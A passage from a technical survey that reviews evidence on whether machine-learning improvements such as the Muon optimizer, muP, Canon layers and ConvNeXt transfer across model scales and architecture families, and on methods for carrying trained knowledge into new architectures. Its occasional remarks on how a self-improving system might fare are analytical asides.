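Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW and ten alternatives on transformers with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Many of the alternatives were claimed to give a 1.4x to 2x speed-up. The team started each optimizer from settings close to those its inventors recommended, then varied one setting at a time. They kept any value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003 and repeated this until no change lowered the loss by that much. Their measure of each alternative's speed-up over AdamW is similar to compute-equivalent gain, but it compares training data instead of compute.

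None of the alternatives to AdamW was more than about 1.4 times as fast. Much of the larger speedup previously reported came from a weak baseline. Several earlier papers had run AdamW with a recipe from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. On a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore be twice as fast as AdamW with the old recipe but no faster than a properly tuned AdamW.

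Using the same settings for every method can also make a comparison unfair, because different methods can need different settings. The optimizer AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while another optimizer, Lion, needed about 0.6. In another test, doubling the learning rate of the optimizer Soap eliminated its lead over a competitor. These results make it more likely that some of the changes in the 2021 test needed retuning, although optimizers may be more sensitive to such settings than architectural changes are.

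*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found the same problem in a test of a new weight-decay rule for Muon. When the rule and the baseline used the same settings, the rule reproduced a reported 1.52x gain. Most of that gain disappeared once the baseline had its own best settings, although the new rule still did slightly better in all four repeated runs. Weak baselines are also a problem outside models that predict the next word. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), which covers models that generate data by gradually removing noise, no alternative beat an equally tuned AdamW on two of the four tasks.

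Implementation details can also affect whether an optimizer looks useful, even when the baseline's learning rate is properly tuned. Sophia, another optimizer with a claimed 2x speed-up, was originally tested against such a baseline, but in Wen and colleagues' code it gave no significant speed-up on models below half a billion parameters. They traced the difference to the original data loader, the program that feeds text to the model. It did not fully shuffle the text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower in that codebase than with fully shuffled text.

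Hardware can have a similar effect. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked two refinements of AdamW above Muon, but Wen and colleagues tested one of the two and found Muon better. They think the results differ mainly because of batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. The benchmark's most thoroughly tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while those of Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000, partly because they had more chips to keep busy. Small batches make updates noisier, which favors optimizers designed to average out noise.

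Even if Muon needs less data, it may not save time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared it with AdamW on two small language models and two image models. Muon did better in every main comparison that gave both optimizers equal data. With equal training time, Muon still did better on the image models, but AdamW did better on the language models because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. Better code can reduce this extra time, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that kept it below 10 percent per step.

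At large scale, such savings can depend on how a developer spreads the work over many chips. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Muon's success at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, partly to luck. The training software of the time happened to store the optimizer's data in long continuous blocks, so few matrices were split between chips. Newer versions no longer store it this way. Moonshot's mixture-of-experts design also kept most matrices small, and its way of dividing the model spread Muon's extra work over the chips with little communication.

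Developers also tune a codebase around the improvements already in it. In the public competition to train a small language model quickly, participants kept adjusting the rest of the program after they adopted Muon. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) therefore treats a record set soon after Muon's introduction as the fairest baseline for a new optimizer, because later records are hard to beat without a lot of retuning. Such tuning could also explain some of the advantage that changes developed in Mesh TensorFlow had in the 2021 test, since they could already have been adjusted to work with the rest of that codebase.

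This kind of dependence would hold back a self-improving system's rivals more than its successors. The system can keep its data loader, chips and training software when it builds the next version, while a rival would have to copy them or adapt the improvement. The advantage lasts only as long as those parts stay the same, as the change in storage method shows.

Improvements still move between companies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, from two other Chinese developers, among the models trained with Muon. This doesn't show how large the gain was in each codebase, but both companies evidently thought adopting Muon was worth the effort.

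### Do the gains shrink in larger models?

In the 2025 tests by Wen and colleagues, the advantage of Muon and similar optimizers over AdamW fell from about 1.4x at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1x at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, lower loss no longer led to better results on practical tasks. With the most training data, models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15 percent on these tasks and those trained with Muon averaged 66.98 percent. A curve fitted to the results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though that is far larger than any model tested.

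By contrast, *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) estimated that AdamW needs 1.55 times as much compute as Muon. The fitted exponents for the two optimizers were nearly equal, at about 0.05, so the gain was roughly constant over the range tested. In *Tune the Baseline First*, the small advantage that survived tuning grew with model size. However, the two largest models had only one run each, and their best settings lay at or just beyond the edge of the range searched.

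Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that weight decay causes part of the decline. In many layers of a modern transformer, normalization cancels the effect of the weights' overall size, so only their direction matters. An update of a given length turns a large weight matrix less than a small one. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, which indirectly controls how fast they turn. The team's method, Hyperball, controls this directly by fixing the length of each update and then rescaling the matrix to its original size.

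At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 percent faster than AdamW, compared with about 10 percent for ordinary Muon, and its advantage grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, its final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the team chose the settings for both runs by hand. *Puro-2B* (2026) measured a 1.19x gain from Hyperball over ordinary Muon on models of 0.17 to 1.7 billion parameters. This is good evidence that Hyperball's benefit transfers to another team's implementation. It also suggests that some improvements fade at larger scale because of a fixable fault in the training recipe.

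A better loss does not always carry over to later training. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared models after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. AdamW did better than Muon once the initial training used enough data, and in larger models this happened at a smaller ratio of data to parameters. The reversal may matter in practice because developers train many models at ratios far above the one that minimizes compute.

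### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Equal tuning takes a lot of compute at full size. A developer can train a small model a hundred times with different learning rates, but usually can't do this with a very large one. A poorly chosen learning rate at the larger size could make a useful change look like a failure. Maximal update parametrization, or muP, which Greg Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a set of rules for carrying the best settings from a narrow model to a wide one.

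A learning rate that works well in a small model may make a wider one unstable. Each of a layer's outputs is a weighted sum of d inputs, where d is the width. Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so their combined effect grows in proportion to d. If a developer widens a model from 256 to 4,096 and keeps the same learning rate, each step changes the layer's outputs about 16 times as much.

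The initial weights behave differently. They are random, so positive and negative terms partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of d. muP therefore uses two rules for the hidden layers, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) sets out: the variance of the initial weights and the learning rate both shrink in proportion to 1/d. A developer would apply them like this:

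1. Build a narrow version of the model, say with width 256, and set its initial weights by the rule.
2. Train it many times with different learning rates and pick the best. Suppose this is 0.008.
3. Widen the model to 4,096. Because the width is 16 times as large, divide the hidden layers' learning rate by 16, which gives 0.0005, and divide the typical size of their initial weights by 4.
4. Train the large model once with these settings.

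The muP rules often help considerably. *GQA-μP* (2026) adapts them to a common memory-saving form of attention. The variance of the best learning rate across model sizes was 1.34 under standard rules, 0.048 under muP, and 0.006 when the team also scaled weight decay.

That last improvement suggests that the theory is incomplete. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that muP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, weight decay is mainly what keeps updates consistent across widths. They concluded that muP acts mainly as warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start, and that a modified warmup schedule can largely replace it.

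Weight decay is not a complete solution either. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that it could not fix setups that were already unstable. Settings also transferred less reliably when the amount of data grew with the model, which is how developers normally scale up. How weight decay should change in that case is still an open question.

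The best learning rate also shifts with depth. When Wen, Dang and colleagues increased a narrow model from 4 layers to 512, it shifted by a factor of about 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with ordinary weight decay, but only about 1.4 with Hyperball.

Researchers can find the best settings at several small sizes and extend the trend instead of relying on theory, but this can also fail. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) found that the learning rate trend for AdamW can bend upward, so a straight line fitted to small models predicts too low a learning rate for larger ones.

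These errors matter for the claim that Muon's advantage shrinks. At 1.2 billion parameters, the 2025 benchmark took its settings from trends fitted to smaller models. The team checked AdamW's predicted settings with a full search at that size and found them nearly optimal, but reported no such check for Muon. If Muon's predicted learning rate was further from its best value than AdamW's was, part of the apparent decline from 1.4x to 1.1x came from tuning. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) claims in its title that optimizers of Muon's type keep their advantage when their settings transfer properly.

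## Tests of the same change in different architecture families

To find out whether an improvement depends on attention, researchers have to try it in a model with a different core mechanism. One of the most detailed attempts was in image recognition, where transformers overtook convolutional networks after 2020 and many people attributed their better performance to attention.

### A convolutional network rebuilt along transformer lines

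In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) tested how much of image transformers' success was due to attention. They changed ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, step by step until it resembled the Swin Transformer in almost everything except attention. Swin is an image transformer that compares each patch of a picture only with others in the same small window. After each step, they measured accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and averaged the results of three runs. They kept the number of operations per image roughly equal to Swin's.

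| Step | Accuracy (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original recipe | 76.1 | |
| Training recipe close to Swin's | 78.8 | +2.7 |
| Different division of layers between stages | 79.4 | +0.6 |
| Input cut into small square patches | 79.5 | +0.1 |
| Separate filter for each feature (depthwise convolution), wider network | 80.5 | +1.0 |
| Blocks that are wide in the middle and narrow at the ends | 80.6 | +0.1 |
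| Depthwise convolution moved to the start of the block | 79.9 | −0.7 |
| Filters enlarged from 3×3 to 7×7 | 80.6 | +0.7 |
| Transformer-style activation function | 80.6 | 0.0 |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.3 | +0.7 |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.4 | +0.1 |
| Layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 81.5 | +0.1 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the image, with extra normalization | 82.0 | +0.5 |
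| Swin Transformer, for comparison | 81.3 | |

The first step changed only the training recipe, adding the AdamW optimizer, stronger regularization and several ways of altering the training images, such as blending two photographs. These changes supplied 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained, or about 46 percent, and the design changes supplied the other 3.2. The new recipe alone closed just over half of the gap between the original ResNet-50 and Swin, so much of the apparent difference between the families came from training. However, some of that gain required extra compute, because the new recipe goes through the images 300 times instead of 90.

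Several steps worked only in combination. Moving the depthwise convolution lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, but it reduced computation enough to allow larger filters, which restored the lost accuracy with fewer operations than before the move. Someone who tested the move alone would have rejected it. Layer normalization rescales the numbers within a single example, whereas batch normalization uses statistics from many examples. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which directly replacing batch normalization with layer normalization made the original ResNet worse, but after the redesign the same swap helped slightly. The training recipe also had to fit the architecture. Averaging the weights during training reduced overfitting in the larger finished models but severely hurt the versions that still had batch normalization.

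The finished network, ConvNeXt, also performed about as well as Swin at larger sizes. With a bigger training set and higher-resolution images, the second-largest version reached 87.5 percent accuracy, against 87.3 for the matching Swin. But the gain from a single change could vary a lot with network size. The wide-middle block added 0.1 points to the small network's accuracy and 0.7 to that of a network with about three times as many operations.

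ConvNeXt is good evidence that design choices used with attention can work without it, but weaker evidence that improvements discovered in one family transfer to another, because each family had borrowed from the other. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had already studied every one of these design choices in convolutional networks, though never all together. Swin had brought back the local windows of convolution because attention over a whole high-resolution image takes too much computation.

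### One component in four language models

A cleaner test adds a single component to several designs and compares the gains. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu did this at Meta with a component he calls a Canon layer, after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody with a delay. A Canon layer lets each token take in information directly from the three tokens before it:

h′(t) = h(t) + w₀⊙h(t) + w₁⊙h(t−1) + w₂⊙h(t−2) + w₃⊙h(t−3)

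Here h(t) is the list of numbers for the token at position t, each w is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This is a very small convolution. A model can use it at four points in each layer, before and inside the attention or recurrent part, and before and inside the feed-forward network. Using it at all four adds less than 0.2 percent to the parameters of the billion-parameter models he tested.

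Attention is an inefficient way to pass information between neighboring tokens. To predict "B" after "A" in a text that contained "A B" earlier, a transformer normally needs two attention layers. The first copies information about "A" into the position of "B", and the second finds that position when "A" comes up again. A Canon layer can do the first step directly. In a small copying test in part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), a one-layer transformer needed lists of at least 128 numbers to copy 500 tokens. With a Canon layer, it needed lists of only 16.

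The idea came to transformers largely from the other side. Short convolutions of this kind go back to H3, an early state-space language model, and the three recurrent designs in Allen-Zhu's tests already use one. The simplest of the three is gated linear attention, or GLA, which stores keys and values in a memory matrix S of fixed size. At each token it fades the old contents and adds the new pair:

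S(t) = S(t−1)·D(t) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ

Gated DeltaNet, or GDN, first looks up what the memory already returns for the new key and writes only the correction:

S(t) = a(t)·S(t−1) + b(t)·[v(t) − a(t)·S(t−1)k(t)]·k(t)ᵀ

In these formulas, k and v are the token's key and value, D and a control the fading, and b sets how strongly the model writes. The third design is Mamba2, a later version of the state-space model Mamba. All three count as recurrent under a broad definition of architecture family, so the main comparison is between them and the transformer.

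Allen-Zhu first used artificial tasks and models with fewer than 100 million parameters. One task lists random links between items and asks which item lies a given number of links away from another. Transformers trained on questions with up to eight links scored near zero on four-link questions, while those with Canon layers scored above 50 percent on eight-link questions. Adding the full set of Canon layers to GLA without its short convolution raised the number of links it could follow from one to four. GDN improved only slightly. Allen-Zhu presents these as differences in how fast a model learns, and thinks an ordinary transformer might reach similar accuracy with enough training.

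Most of these differences disappeared in a more realistic test, which used models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. Changing only the random seed moved benchmark scores by up to 4 points, more than the gap between most of the architectures. A university group running this experiment could reasonably have concluded that Canon layers do nothing for an ordinary transformer.

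For part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, nearly all on 1 trillion tokens. The largest cost about $100,000 each. Models of the same size had the same data, data order, random seed, depth and width. The recurrent designs also had equal amounts of memory and divided their parameters the same way. For GLA and GDN, he used improved versions with a much smaller output gate, which frees as much as a third of the recurrent layer's parameters. He trained every model at its two or three best learning rates.

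The table shows how many points Canon layers added at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, in that order. MMLU is a large set of exam questions, and BabiLong is a set of questions about facts scattered through long irrelevant text.

| Design | Average of 13 standard benchmarks | MMLU | BabiLong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | +1.2, +1.5, +0.8 | +2.5, +2.9, +1.8 | +9.3, +7.0, +4.0 |
| GLA | +2.8, +1.2, +0.4 | +5.8, +3.2, +1.7 | +2.1, +1.3, −2.6 |
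| GDN | +1.4, +0.5, +0.2 | +3.0, +1.7, +0.9 | +1.1, +1.7, +2.1 |
| Mamba2 | 0.0, +1.2, −0.1 | −2.3, +2.2, 0.0 | +0.9, +0.1, +3.1 |

Canon layers transfer clearly to GLA, partly to GDN and hardly at all to Mamba2. Many of the individual differences are too small to trust, since MMLU scores move by 2 or 3 points between checkpoints of the same run and Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of repeating seeds. The ordering of the recurrent designs is more reliable, because Canon layers lowered the training loss most in GLA and least in Mamba2 at every size and learning rate. The 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba2 with Canon layers also stayed 2 to 3 MMLU points below its baseline throughout the second half of training, which contradicts the 2025 paper's claim that adding them never hurts.

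The amount of transfer also depends on scale. Allen-Zhu measured how many fewer training tokens a model with Canon layers needs to match the final MMLU score of the same design without them. As size increased from 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters, the reduction was about 25, 32 and then 28 percent for the transformer, and 62, 40 and then 24 percent for GLA. A 28 percent reduction means the model makes as much progress with each token as the old one did with about 1.39 tokens, and a 24 percent reduction corresponds to 1.32. On a log scale, GLA's gain was therefore about 84 percent of the transformer's at 8 billion parameters but more than three times the transformer's at 1.3 billion, so a test at only one size would have been a poor guide to the others.

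One reason for caution is that Allen-Zhu invented the component and is the sole author of both papers. Another is that the transformer received more changes than the recurrent designs. It got Canon layers at all four points and a reduced form of rotary position encoding, whereas the others kept their existing short convolution and gained layers at three points. Some outside support comes from two very large open models, Inkling and Marin 535B-A23B, whose developers have since added short convolutions, presumably because they found them useful. This doesn't tell us how large the gain was.

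### Gains that the new design already has

Allen-Zhu attributes the uneven results to Canon layers helping most where a design has the least local mixing of its own. An ordinary transformer has none apart from attention. GDN and Mamba2 have a short convolution and a more elaborate memory, which he thinks partly serves the same purpose. The comparison between GLA and GDN supports this. Without Canon layers, GDN led GLA on the standard average by 1.1, 0.7 and 0.4 points at the three sizes. With them, the two were never more than 0.3 points apart, and their training curves nearly coincided. GDN still led by about 1 point on MMLU at the two larger sizes, so its extra components may still help.

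This kind of failure does much less harm than it appears to. Suppose a component makes a transformer 1.3x as efficient but does nothing for a successor architecture that already does the same job in another way. The measured transfer is zero, but a system that switches to the successor loses nothing, because the successor's efficiency already includes the benefit. If instead the component can't work in the new design and nothing replaces it, the system loses the factor of 1.3.

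Removing the suspected duplicate can distinguish between these cases, which adding a component to a new design can't do. When Allen-Zhu took the built-in convolution out of Mamba2 in the 2025 tests, its performance dropped to that of GLA, so much of Mamba2's advantage had come from a part that most descriptions of state-space models treat as a minor detail. Removing GDN's convolution hardly affected its results on ordinary text but ruined them on two of the artificial tasks.

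Within the transformer, position encoding and Canon layers overlap in a similar way. Transformers without any position encoding scored close to zero on the artificial tasks. Adding Canon layers brought them level with transformers that had both Canon layers and full rotary encoding, and a version that kept the encoding on only a quarter of its dimensions did better than either. Rotary encoding apparently gets much of its value from helping attention find nearby tokens, so it adds less when another component already does that.

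In other cases the change conflicts with the architecture itself. A mixture-of-experts layer sends neighboring tokens to different experts, so a Canon layer inside the experts has no direct access to the tokens it needs. Allen-Zhu therefore used Canon layers only in the other three positions. In his tests, a transformer with 32 experts could acquire only about a tenth as much knowledge as an ordinary one when each fact appeared only 100 times, and the three remaining Canon layers recovered at least half of the lost capacity.

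Expert layers should in principle also work in models without attention, because they replace the feed-forward network, which the GLA, GDN and Mamba2 models in these tests all have. But Allen-Zhu added experts only to transformers, so his tests don't show whether this works. The slow learning he found there could be milder or more severe in a recurrent model.

None of these components made the recurrent models as accurate as transformers at recalling details from earlier in a text. In the 2026 tests, Allen-Zhu gave models a short list of birth years, followed it with unrelated text and asked for one of the years. After 500 tokens of unrelated text, transformers answered correctly at least 99.5 percent of the time, while the recurrent models ranged from 72 to 98 percent. At 2,000 tokens, none of the recurrent models exceeded 73 percent. Yet GLA and GDN with Canon layers scored higher than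 the transformers on the standard benchmark average at every model size, so those benchmarks alone would not have revealed the difference in recall.

The likely cause is that a recurrent model has to compress the text into its fixed-size memory. Allen-Zhu calculated for one of his artificial tasks that the memory was hundreds of times larger than the text required, so he blames errors in writing and reading it, not a lack of space. He suggests hybrid models as a practical solution, but a hybrid keeps some attention rather than transferring its benefit to a recurrent mechanism.

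### Rankings that change with scale

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) reported an earlier result similar to the finding that GLA's gain shrinks as models grow. The team, mostly at Google, trained over 100 models with ten kinds of architecture, from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Most were transformer variants, but some replaced attention with convolutions or simpler ways of mixing tokens. The team trained all the models with the same codebase, text and number of steps, then trained them further on language-understanding tasks.

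The best architecture at one size was often not the best at another. The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). Gated feed-forward layers, one of the most successful changes in the 2021 Google retest, lowered the transformer's loss by 0.05 at about 740 million parameters but did not lower it at about 2.9 billion. Performer, an early design that approximates attention with less computation, fell further behind on language tasks as it grew.

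Lower loss also carried over to practical tasks much better in some architectures than in others. The largest lightweight convolution model scored 64.1 on SuperGLUE, while the largest ordinary transformer scored 81.5. MLP-Mixer, which mixes tokens with fixed learned weights instead of attention, lowered its loss from 2.15 to 1.61 as it grew, but its SuperGLUE score rose only from 55.1 to 58.9. Tay and colleagues suggest that such tasks often require a model to compare two passages, which convolutions are poorly suited to do.

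To summarize how well each architecture scaled, the team fitted a line to performance against compute. The ordinary transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54. Gated feed-forward layers gave 0.49, lightweight convolutions 0.32 and Performer 0.25. The team concluded that small changes to the transformer usually don't affect how it scales, but changes to its core mechanism do. One exception is the Universal Transformer, which had a slope of 0.50 even though it reuses the same layer repeatedly, a fairly drastic change.

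The shared training recipe came from T5, as in the 2021 retest, so it probably favored the ordinary transformer, which may explain part of that model's steeper slope. The best settings for an unusual architecture might also change faster as the model grows. Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled up their largest mixture-of-experts model poorly, so its disappointing result is weak evidence about expert layers.

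Allen-Zhu's 2026 experiments test a similar question with newer designs and separately tuned learning rates, though they are not a replication. Not every lower-compute alternative to attention fails as Performer did. Without Canon layers, GLA scored 0.8 points below the transformer on the standard average at 1.3 billion parameters, and 0.7 points above it at both 3 and 8 billion. The ranking again changed with size, but this time in favor of the design without standard attention. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the recurrent models generally trained in smaller batches with more updates.

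Because of these reversals, a system that uses small experiments to choose its own successor could discard a design that only wins at a larger size, or keep one whose advantage disappears as size grows. Small-scale tests can still be useful if they measure the right thing. Allen-Zhu's artificial tasks predicted several of the later results, including the near-tie between GLA and GDN, but not the size of the gains on real text.

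### The hardware lottery

An architecture can also look bad because nobody has built good code or chips for it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out the training method and the basic convolutional design by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks did not gain wide acceptance until the early 2010s. She attributes much of the delay to ordinary processors, which were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at it. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two processor cores and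 four graphics chips.

Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP or Prolog, programming languages that made it easy to write logical rules but awkward to build neural networks. Hooker thinks this helped keep rule-based AI popular.

Today's specialized chips could hold back newer ideas, as ordinary processors once held back neural networks. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. Their operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on graphics chips and Google's AI chips, because both are heavily tuned for matrix multiplication. This doesn't show that capsule networks would have won on different hardware, and Hooker admits that such questions are very hard to answer, since nobody can rerun history with other chips.

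Canon layers provide a more measurable example. The first version relied on general-purpose code and slowed the two halves of a training step by 12.4 and 14.1 percent. Allen-Zhu later merged each Canon layer with a neighboring operation, which cut the slowdown to between 2.1 and 3.3 percent without changing the layer's mathematics. If we combine these figures with the 28 percent token saving at 8 billion parameters, the training speedup rises from about 1.2x to about 1.35x. It also helped that Mamba had already made short convolutions popular, so fast code for them existed and programs for running finished models already supported them.

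Researchers can partly correct for this by reporting one comparison with equal numbers of operations or tokens and another with equal time. A design that wins the first but loses the second may only need better code, or it may contain steps that no chip can run in parallel, as an LSTM does, and finding out requires writing the better code. Comparing designs at equal operations is not perfectly neutral either, because designers who have worked with one kind of chip for years tend to develop ideas that suit it.

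An AI system that writes good low-level code could greatly reduce the software part of this problem, but the chips would take longer to change. Hooker cites estimates that a new generation takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million to develop, and notes that a chip only pays off if it is used for more than about three years. Manufacturers therefore prefer to optimize for established designs. A successor built mainly from matrix multiplications, as GLA and GDN are, can use most of the existing hardware, but a more radical design might have to be considerably better in principle to perform as well as existing designs in practice.

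### Transfer by type of improvement

What an improvement acts on is a fairly good guide to whether it will transfer to another architecture family. The table combines the results above with the reasons for expecting each type of improvement to transfer or not.

| What the improvement acts on | Evidence across families | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Altered training images formed part of the recipe that raised ResNet-50 by 2.7 points. All four language designs did well on the same rewritten web text, but Allen-Zhu did not test whether better text helped each of them equally. | Any design can learn from better examples, though some may learn more from them than others. |
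| Optimizer and training recipe | AdamW was part of the same 2.7-point gain. Weight averaging hurt networks with batch normalization. | An optimizer needs only gradients, which every network of this kind provides, but the best settings depend on the layers. |
| Normalization | Layer normalization made the original ResNet worse and the redesigned one slightly better. | It keeps numbers in a workable range, and the surrounding layers determine which method does this best. |
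| Position encoding | Canon layers took over much of the work of rotary encoding in transformers. | It supplies information about order that attention lacks and a recurrent network gets from reading in sequence. |
| Mixing of neighboring tokens | Canon layers helped transformers and GLA most, GDN less and Mamba2 little. | The gain depends on how much local mixing the design already does. |
| Attention | ConvNeXt matched Swin on images without it. Recurrent language models still retrieved facts less reliably than transformers. | Another mechanism can replace it where nearby information is enough, but not where the model needs exact access to distant tokens. |
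| Low-level kernels (the code for one operation on one chip) | Canon layers could reuse code written for Mamba's convolutions. Capsule networks ran badly on chips tuned for matrix multiplication. | The code carries over only if the new design uses the same operation. |

The types of improvement that should transfer best, such as better optimizers and data, have the weakest direct evidence. Liu and colleagues changed the optimizer, the regularization, the treatment of images and the length of training all at once, so nobody can tell from their result how much AdamW contributed. A proper test would train a transformer and a recurrent model with both an old and a new optimizer, retune all four combinations and repeat this at several sizes. A test of data would compare two collections of text in the same way. Such experiments take far more compute than adding a component to one model, but they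 would matter a great deal for self-improvement. A system that gets most of its gains from data and optimizers stands to lose much less by changing its architecture than one that has mostly refined attention.

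## Moving what a trained model has learned into another architecture

A new architecture can't do anything useful until it has trained weights, and better code doesn't automatically improve the weights a system already has. A faster low-level program for attention speeds up a trained transformer immediately because it performs the same calculation on the same numbers. A better optimizer helps a finished model only if someone trains it further. A new core mechanism makes some of the old weights unusable as they are, because they belong to operations the new design lacks.

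A system that changes its architecture therefore has to recover what it learned or be trained again, and training is the expensive part of building a large model. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, describes the knowledge in today's large models as, in practice, "locked to their architecture". Its example is Qwen3-8B, an open transformer that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens. Researchers have tried to avoid repeating such training by averaging the weights of two models, connecting their internal representations, or training the new model to imitate the old one.

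### Averaging weights

The simplest method averages the corresponding weights of two trained models with the same architecture. This works well when developers fine-tuned both models from the same starting model. It usually fails when the models started from different random weights, even if they learned the same task equally well.

Averaging the weights of two networks can erase what both have learned, even if they compute the same function. Suppose a small network has two positive inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, and has learned to compute x₁ − x₂. In model A, the first unit passes on x₁ with an output weight of +1, and the second passes on x₂ with an output weight of −1. Model B has the same units in the opposite order, so its output is always the same as model A's. When the weights are averaged, each unit receives half of x₁ and half of x₂, and its output weight is the mean of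 +1 and −1, which is zero. The averaged network therefore outputs zero for every input.

Researchers measure this problem with the loss barrier, which *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) defines for two sets of weights a and b as

B(a, b) = max over λ of { L(λa + (1−λ)b) − [λL(a) + (1−λ)L(b)] }

Here L is the loss and λ runs from 0 to 1, so the barrier is the largest extra loss on the straight line between the models. If it is close to zero, averaging the models is safe. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) cites an early experiment in which networks that had the same initial weights but saw their data in different orders still had a barrier close to zero between them. Presumably the shared start kept most units in matching roles.

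Averaging models with different starting weights usually requires reordering one model's units to match the other's. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) did this for small image transformers and then refined the match by training. The loss barrier between the models vanished within one or two passes through the data, but without the initial matching, some of it remained after 15 passes. However, *Do We Really Need Permutations?* found that averaging worked without any reordering in sufficiently wide networks.

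All of these methods require each weight in one model to have a counterpart in the other. The weights of a transformer and a recurrent network don't match up this way, so averaging can pool what several copies of a system have learned but can't move it into a new architecture.

### Connecting internal representations

Models with different weights may still represent the same text in related ways. To use this similarity, a researcher runs the same texts through both models, records the list of numbers each produces at a chosen layer, and fits a matrix that converts one model's lists into the other's. In model stitching, the first model processes a new text up to the chosen layer, the matrix converts the result, and the later layers of the second model produce the output.

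Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, tested the translation step on four small transformers and a Mamba model, all from different developers. They fitted each matrix on 128 short texts. They then translated the first model's version of a new text and checked whether its closest match among the second model's versions of 32 texts came from the same text. At the final layer, the match was correct 82 percent of the time on one collection of texts and 85 percent on another, against 3 percent by chance. The best single result, 97 percent, was between Mamba and a transformer, which suggests that separately formed concepts are more mutually readable than Yudkowsky expected in 2008.

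The match was weaker in the middle layers, where accuracy fell to between 56 and 67 percent. Nearly all the variation in the transformers' representations there lay along two dimensions, but in Mamba those two accounted for only 10 to 20 percent. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) similarly found that Mamba models spread their representations over more dimensions than comparable transformers. Translation also worked poorly for symbols. A stricter version of the method, which could only rotate the representations, did better than the ordinary matrices at the final layer but found the right mathematical expression among ten only 30 percent of the time.

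Recognizing a text among 32 is far easier than continuing it, and Gabriel and colleagues did not feed the translated numbers into another model's layers. They tested whether the shared space could help choose the best of the five models for each question, but in four kinds of task it never beat always using the strongest one. The experiments ran on a single laptop, so larger models might behave differently. Even a perfect connector would have a drawback for a system that is meant to replace its own architecture, because the combined system would still have to run part of the old network.

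### Distillation

In distillation, a new model, the student, learns to imitate a trained one, the teacher. The student usually learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. If the teacher gives "coffee" 60 percent and "tea" 35 percent, the student learns about both words from one example, while the original text contains only one of them. Training reduces the sum of p·log(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. The sum is zero when p and q are equal for every token.

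Imitating outputs works between any two designs that use the same tokens. Transformers and recurrent models also allow a shortcut, because their core mechanisms are mathematically related. If we leave out the step in attention that turns the scores into proportions, the output for a query q(t), with keys k(i) and values v(i), is

y(t) = Σ v(i)·[k(i)ᵀq(t)] = [Σ v(i)k(i)ᵀ]·q(t) = S(t)·q(t)

where the sums run over all tokens up to t. The matrix S(t) doesn't depend on the query, so a model can update it as it reads, by the rule S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ. This is the memory of gated linear attention without the fading. The weights that produce a transformer's queries, keys and values therefore have a natural place in a recurrent layer. The omitted step matters a great deal, however, so the copied weights only provide a starting point. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) first trains a recurrent form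 of attention to imitate that step and only then moves to Mamba.

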